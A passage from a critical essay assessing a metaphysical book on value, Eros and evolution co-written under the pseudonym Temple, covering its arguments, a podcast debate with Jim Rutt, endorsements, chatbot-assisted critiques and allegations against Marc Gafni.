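In the conversation with Segall, Gafni applies the method to people's need to feel intended and welcome in the universe. He says this need "discloses" that they really are, because clarified needs show what reality is like. Needs can be evidence of what exists. Hunger is good evidence that food exists, since animals that hungered for something unobtainable would have died out. Similarly, babies who sought care were more likely to survive because there were people around to give it, so the need to feel wanted is evidence that parents exist, but not that the universe wanted anyone.

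### From "is" to "ought"

Visser thinks the book commits the naturalistic fallacy by concluding from the growth of complexity and inner life that evolution has intrinsic value. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that facts about how things are do not by themselves entail how anyone ought to act. G. E. Moore, who named the fallacy in 1903, made the related point that one can always ask whether some natural property is good.

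An endnote in the published book directs worried readers to proposition 37, according to whose title anthro-ontology and evolving principles take us "beyond the naturalistic fallacy". Read with proposition 36 and the introduction, this suggests the following answer. A person looks within and finds that intimacy is good, recognises the same drive elsewhere in nature, and concludes that intimacy is a value of the universe. Because she started with a value, she never deduces an "ought" from a bare "is".

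This avoids the fallacy, but it reduces the book's physics and biology to illustration. If someone already knows from within that intimacy is good, the water molecule adds nothing to their reasons, and if they don't know it, the molecule gives them no reason to believe it. Moore's question also comes back in a new form. Temple says the principles describe what the universe "aspires to", but people often aspire to bad things, so one can still ask whether the universe aspires to anything good. Visser accepts that any metaphysical system needs axioms, but he objects that Temple sometimes presents this one as demonstrated.

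### When inner disclosures conflict

If everything depends on looking within, disagreements about what people see there matter a great deal. Visser imagines one mystic who experiences loving unity with the cosmos and another who experiences tragic absurdity, and asks what could decide between them. Temple's answer, in proposition 38, is that truths are reliable when several sciences and the great traditions converge on them.

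Most cultures praise fairness and care for children, and an ethic that ignored this agreement would be suspect. But human beings also share an evolutionary history, which could explain the agreement without a cosmic field of value. The traditions also disagree about some of Temple's boldest claims. Temple makes desire and uniqueness First Principles, but Buddhists teach that craving causes suffering, and Huxley, summarizing perennial philosophy, wrote that the more there is of self, the less there is of God.

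Gafni's reply, which he gives to Segall, is that both Eastern and Western traditions confuse uniqueness with separateness, and that a person can give up being separate without giving up being unique. He could be right, but then a great many contemplatives have misread their own experience, and a reader needs some reason to think that Gafni's reading is the clarified one. It would help to teach the seven steps to people who have never seen the list and compare what they find.

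Temple's "evolving perennialism", the view that the core values are eternal and yet evolve, makes such disagreements harder to settle. Visser finds the view unstable because it is unclear whether the values are necessary truths, patterns that emerge over time or useful stories. On one coherent reading, a principle such as intimacy stays the same while taking new forms, first among atoms and later in families. That reading removes the contradiction, but people still have to decide whether a new practice develops an old value or corrupts it.

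### Harm, competition and rival cosmologies

*A Threefold Cosmological Critique* compares Temple's principles with two similar systems. The cosmologist Brian Swimme describes eleven "powers" of the universe, including allurement, homeostasis and cataclysm. Richard Tarnas, a historian of ideas, works with archetypes that astrologers associate with the sun, moon and planets. Attraction is central to all three systems. In a review of Swimme's *Cosmogenesis*, Segall also describes a creative attraction that draws the universe onward. This agreement is weak support for Temple, because Tarnas relies on astrology, which has no good evidence behind it, and all three thinkers argue largely by analogy. *A Threefold Cosmological Critique* sees no way to falsify any of the systems and doubts that their principles can be found in gravity or atomic bonds.

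The writer's sharper point is that in Swimme's and Tarnas's systems each power can help or hurt, so attraction can produce a happy marriage or a ruinous obsession, while Temple's principles are wholly good. Temple does not count their harmful forms as real instances, so fusion is not intimacy, and selfish zero-sum competition is "pseudo-Eros". The writer asks how anyone could tell the real instances from the harmful forms, since the cells of a body, one of Temple's examples of intimacy, have given up most of their independence, and people who lived that way would look coerced.

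A drug cartel raises an even harder problem. Its members may share an identity while remaining distinct people, recognise one another, feel for one another, hold the same values and pursue the same goal. They meet every condition in the equation. Temple could say that "value" in the equation means true value, which the cartel lacks. But then one must know what is truly valuable before one can recognise intimacy, so intimacy can't help explain what value is.

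The writer also complains that Temple treats autonomy and competition as secondary. This complaint is fairer about competition than about autonomy, since freedom, uniqueness and personhood are all on the list. Predators and prey have shaped each other for hundreds of millions of years, and a theory whose values come from evolution needs a fuller account of competition than that it is a distorted form of love. Stein concedes to Segall that Eros includes distancing and breaking as well as bringing together. That makes the theory more realistic, but then telling someone to follow Eros doesn't help them decide whether to leave a marriage.

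Proposition 34 addresses evil. Theodicies try to explain why suffering exists if God or the universe is good. According to the *Threefold Critique*, the book finds them all inadequate. Gafni tells Segall that he once spent six months in Jerusalem reading theodicies and concluded that none holds up "in the face of burning children". He thinks attempts to explain such suffering away are obscene.

The theory's treatment of evil is one of its more honest parts, and it answers the charge that Temple sees only good in the universe. In the proposition's title, Temple goes further and claims that facing evil ultimately demonstrates the reality of value. There is a good argument for part of that claim, since a burning child would not be an outrage if nothing really mattered. But the child's pain is enough to make it an outrage, whether or not the universe had any values before there were children.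 Temple also needs a theodicy, which someone who believes that value began with creatures who can suffer does not. A universe that has been moving toward love from the beginning should not contain so much agony, and the book doesn't explain why it does.

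## Endorsements, reviews and debate

Wouter Torfs and Stephanie Valcke came to the theory by looking within, as its authors recommend. In their foreword to Temple's *Homo Amor Manifesto*, they write that they "recognized it to be true" more than they understood it to be so. They met Gafni in the summer of 2016, at a weekend he taught for a group of chief executives in France, and have studied with him weekly for eight years. They place him alongside Plato, Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci. They are co-presidents of the Office for the Future, the holding organisation for the Center for World Philosophy and Religion.

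Torfs and Valcke disclose all of this, but they are students who help to run the authors' organisation, so their endorsement is not independent. Part of their story also counts against the book, because it suggests that people can build a good workplace on shared values without believing that the universe contains them. They say they have always run their companies on values, and they credit this approach with making Torfs's firm the best place to work in Belgium for ten years in a row. Yet they thought of those values as a useful social construct until Gafni "woke us up".

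Wilber's support is not independent either, since he is a co-author. On Temple's podcast, Gafni thanks John Mackey for making his work with Wilber possible, and calls the book the fulfilment of a commitment to Mackey. A more independent supporter would be Iain McGilchrist, the psychiatrist and philosopher who wrote *The Matter with Things*. Stein told Rutt that McGilchrist shares the authors' view that value is more basic than consciousness. But an endorsement of the book in McGilchrist's own words is hard to find, and sharing that view does not imply approval of the forty-two propositions.

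### The argument with Jim Rutt

Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, tested the theory much harder. He talked with Stein and Gafni for more than an hour and a half on The Jim Rutt Show, in *EP 314 Zak Stein and Marc Gafni on the Nature of Everything* (2025). He promised to look for the most reasonable reading of their view before deciding that he disagreed with it. Then he asked what they meant by saying consciousness and attention are part of the fabric of the universe.

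Gafni started with the first atoms, which formed about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He said that electrons and nuclei in some sense turned toward each other, and that something new came of it. He granted that electrons don't pay attention as people do. Stein added that physicists simply posit gravity, so he saw no reason why "allurement" should be a worse word for things coming together. However, physicists can use their theory of gravity to calculate how fast a stone will fall, and calling the fall "allurement" adds nothing to that calculation.

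On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt argued that consciousness is a biological process that evolved late. He traced it back from humans to chimpanzees, monkeys and frogs, but no further, though some researchers extend it to fish or insects. A frog will strike at a fly-shaped outline four times the normal size if it is also four times as far away, which suggests that its attention does little more than register whether a fly seems to be there. Rutt borrowed the philosopher John Searle's comparison of consciousness to digestion, which is a process that the stomach and other organs carry out together rather than a thing anyone can point to.

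Rutt also argued that attention involves alternatives. A man whose wife calls from upstairs may or may not listen, but the same chemicals at the same temperature and pressure always react the same way. He also thinks new levels of complexity bring new concepts, so sexual attraction made no sense before sex evolved. Gafni replied that sex was a late expression of an Eros that had already been at work for billions of years. Rutt answered that new forms happen without anything calling them into being, and then survive or die out, partly by luck.

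Rutt's most difficult question was what value could mean in organic chemistry just before life began. Stein said that whatever was selected from the many possible reactions shows what was valuable. He had made the same argument to Segall, and Rutt's reply made its weakness easier to see. The sugars in living things are right-handed, but Rutt thinks their mirror images would have worked just as well if the rest of the chemistry had also been reversed. If chance settled the matter, the success of right-handed sugars is not evidence of what the universe prefers. Gafni responded that this mixture of limits and open possibilities was what he meant by a field of value. But such a field would fit either outcome, so it doesn't explain why right-handed sugars prevailed.

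Near the end, Rutt offered a compromise. He said that if the category is thin enough, it includes both an electron and a proton and a man and a woman at a disco, since in each case things move toward each other. Stein accepted this, but it weakened his argument, because the category then also includes a rock falling on someone's head, and nobody would call the rock's approach valuable. Gafni also welcomed Rutt's view that patterns are as real as atoms, and said that these patterns were what he called First Principles and First Values. But Rutt can believe that a hurricane is a real pattern without thinking that there is anything good about it.

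The authors did better on ethics. Rutt said his moral convictions have no foundation and came from his family, his neighbourhood and the people he worked with, but that he would kill for some of those convictions. Gafni replied that killing for them would be crazy if the values were made up. That conclusion is hasty, since parents will risk their lives for a child without any theory about where their love comes from.

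Stein made a more careful argument, based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops. People who learn to build bridges are learning about something real, because a bad bridge falls down in any culture. Stein thinks reality constrains moral learning in the same way. His example was that people almost everywhere condemn lying to one's family. Rutt answered that he had never called morality arbitrary. He said that human nature and game theory limit it, and that families whose members deceive one another tend to break up and raise fewer children.

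Rutt's explanation of the rule against lying is at least as good as Stein's, and it doesn't depend on cosmic values. But it doesn't explain what was wrong with the Aztecs' way of life, which he said would horrify us. Their society was powerful and stable enough to last for generations, so he cannot show by game theory alone that sacrificing captives was wrong. Rutt had part of an answer in his earlier remark that everything changes once a creature can suffer. By that standard the sacrifices were wrong whatever the Aztecs believed, but neither side pursued the idea.

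They also did not finish discussing machine consciousness. Rutt chairs the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which takes no position on whether a machine can be conscious but will try to show that one can. He expects the first conscious machines, if there are any, to differ from animals as much as an industrial digester, a steel tank full of microorganisms and acid, differs from a stomach. They might attend to many things at once, which mammals and birds apparently cannot do. Gafni objected to the term "machine consciousness" but returned to attention in nature without explaining his objection.

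The title of Gafni's 2025 book includes the claim that artificial intelligence doesn't feel. He needs to explain why, because if every electron has a trace of inner life, so do the electrons in a computer chip. Gafni could reply that a collection of feeling parts need not feel anything as a whole, but then he must say why the parts of a brain combine into one mind and the parts of a computer do not. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Visser raises it against the whole theory in *Debunking Gafni & Stein's CosmoErotic Humanism* and sides with Rutt on nearly everything.

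### Sympathetic readers

Pollock is a friendly critic, so his complaints are more telling than his praise. His organisation, Life Itself, had argued since 2017 that a better culture needs agreement on basic views and values. In its notes to his second interview with Stein, *The Sacred Ethics of Measurement & A New Archetype of Wise Agency*, Life Itself presents the conversation as supporting the book.

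Overall, Pollock gives a "massive 'yes'" to the need for universal principles, but says this is the easy part. He wants to know how such principles would come about, and finds a lot of theory and little practice in the book. He prefers McGilchrist, whose evidence he thinks is richer and more concrete, and whose prose gives readers some experience of the kind of knowing it describes.

Pollock blames much of the difficulty on jargon. He cuts the repetition from "zero-sum rivalrous conflict governed by win/lose metrics" and is left with "conflict". That goes slightly too far, because Temple distinguishes win/lose rivalry from healthy competition, though Pollock also says he would like richer examples of that distinction. The jargon makes old problems look new. When Pollock rewrites the diagnosis in ordinary words, he finds it much more mundane and the problem much harder to solve.

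Commenters on the Integral Life forum, a site for followers of Wilber's work, make similar complaints about length and clarity in response to a long video interview about the book. Some commented before watching all of it. One gave up early because it felt like walking in on a specialist discussion that had already started. Another suspects the word "erotic" is meant to attract an audience and thinks it undermines the message. Others enjoy Gafni's storytelling and say it softens the abstractions. One commenter explains evolving perennialism more clearly than Temple does, suggesting that the values may have been there all along while people's understanding of them evolves.

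The authors have continued the discussion with Wilber on Temple's podcast, in dialogues posted in April and May 2026. These are working sessions among co-authors, but Wilber asks some useful questions, such as why Gafni defines value as a "quality of irreducible rightness" instead of just saying goodness. The two also agree that a value becomes "anti-value" when it breaks away from all the others, and Gafni's example is the desire for power in *The Lord of the Rings*. This gives Temple a better answer to the problem of the drug cartel, whose members may be truly loyal to one another but have separated that loyalty from any concern for their victims. Temple would still have to show which other values must constrain their loyalty.

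The authors also disagree about the question that Rutt pressed. Stein told Rutt that, while they were writing the book, Wilber questioned using the language of inner life below a certain level of nature, whereas Gafni and Stein wanted to extend it as far down as they could. The shared pseudonym hides this disagreement over one of the book's central claims.

Brendan Graham Dempsey and Layman Pascal join another episode to discuss metamodernism, a movement that tries to recover shared meaning without ignoring postmodern criticism. Gafni tells them that evil is more than the result of trauma. Dempsey, drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche, suggests understanding evil as a failure to bring out health and vitality in people. Gafni replies that Nietzsche relied on the traditions he attacked, since he assumed that vitality really was valuable. Gafni may be right about Nietzsche, but Dempsey can defend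 flourishing as good for those who flourish, which does not require a value older than life.

### Visser and the chatbots

Visser is the book's most persistent critic, and he writes many of his essays with AI chatbots. He used Grok for his review of the Rutt episode, and the published text still contains what looks like an instruction to the chatbot to add an introduction about the three speakers. He wrote *A Philosophical Assessment of the 42 Propositions* with ChatGPT from a list of the propositions, before he had found the full text.

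Visser's objections about evolution, conflicting inner experiences and democratic procedures are reasonable, and a chatbot's help in drafting them does not make them worse. His claims about what the book lacks are less reliable. He complains that the project does not define its terms or engage with counterarguments, but a list of chapter titles is not enough to judge that. Temple defines intimacy at length and discusses both the naturalistic fallacy and the problem of evil, though the answers are too short.

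The Grok review that Visser appends to *First Principles, First Scandals?* contains a similar mistake. It includes the question of why the authors would need a pseudonym to hide their identities, although they print their real names in the book. Its complaint about the lack of a roadmap, pilot communities or falsifiable predictions is fairer.

### The dispute over Gafni's credibility

In that essay, Visser also argues that allegations of sexual misconduct against Gafni damage a philosophy about intimacy. The news agency JTA's *4 quotes by ex-Orthodox rabbi Marc Gafni* (2015) reported that Gafni was accused of repeatedly molesting a 13-year-old girl over nine months, beginning in 1980. He disputed the accusation, telling the *Jewish Week* in 2004 that she was "14 going on 35, and I never forced her". Tablet's *Understanding the Marc Gafni Story, Part II* refers to his "admission of the incidents",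 so his denial does not cover everything.

These allegations, which do not concern Stein or Wilber, bear on whether readers should trust Gafni, but they do not settle whether the book's arguments are sound. Readers can check the reasoning about coordination or evolution without trusting any of the authors. Trust matters more for anthro-ontology, because Temple asks readers to learn about value from "clarified" desires, and there is no agreed test of whether a teacher has clarified a desire. Visser is right that a movement built around such teaching needs strong safeguards for its students.

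### Attention from scholars and AI safety researchers

General web searches turn up no review of the book in an academic journal and no response to it from AI safety researchers, though such searches can easily miss specialist journals and forums. The book's wider readership also seems modest. AbeBooks lists a second edition, "Updated with new insights", and shows 38 Goodreads ratings averaging four stars out of five.

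The closest thing to academic attention came before the book, when the *Journal of Integral Theory and Practice* devoted an entire issue to Gafni's theory of the Unique Self, according to the episode notes for The Jim Rutt Show. The journal specialises in the school of thought that Wilber founded, and the issue was about Gafni's earlier work, so it is no substitute for an outside review of Temple's arguments.
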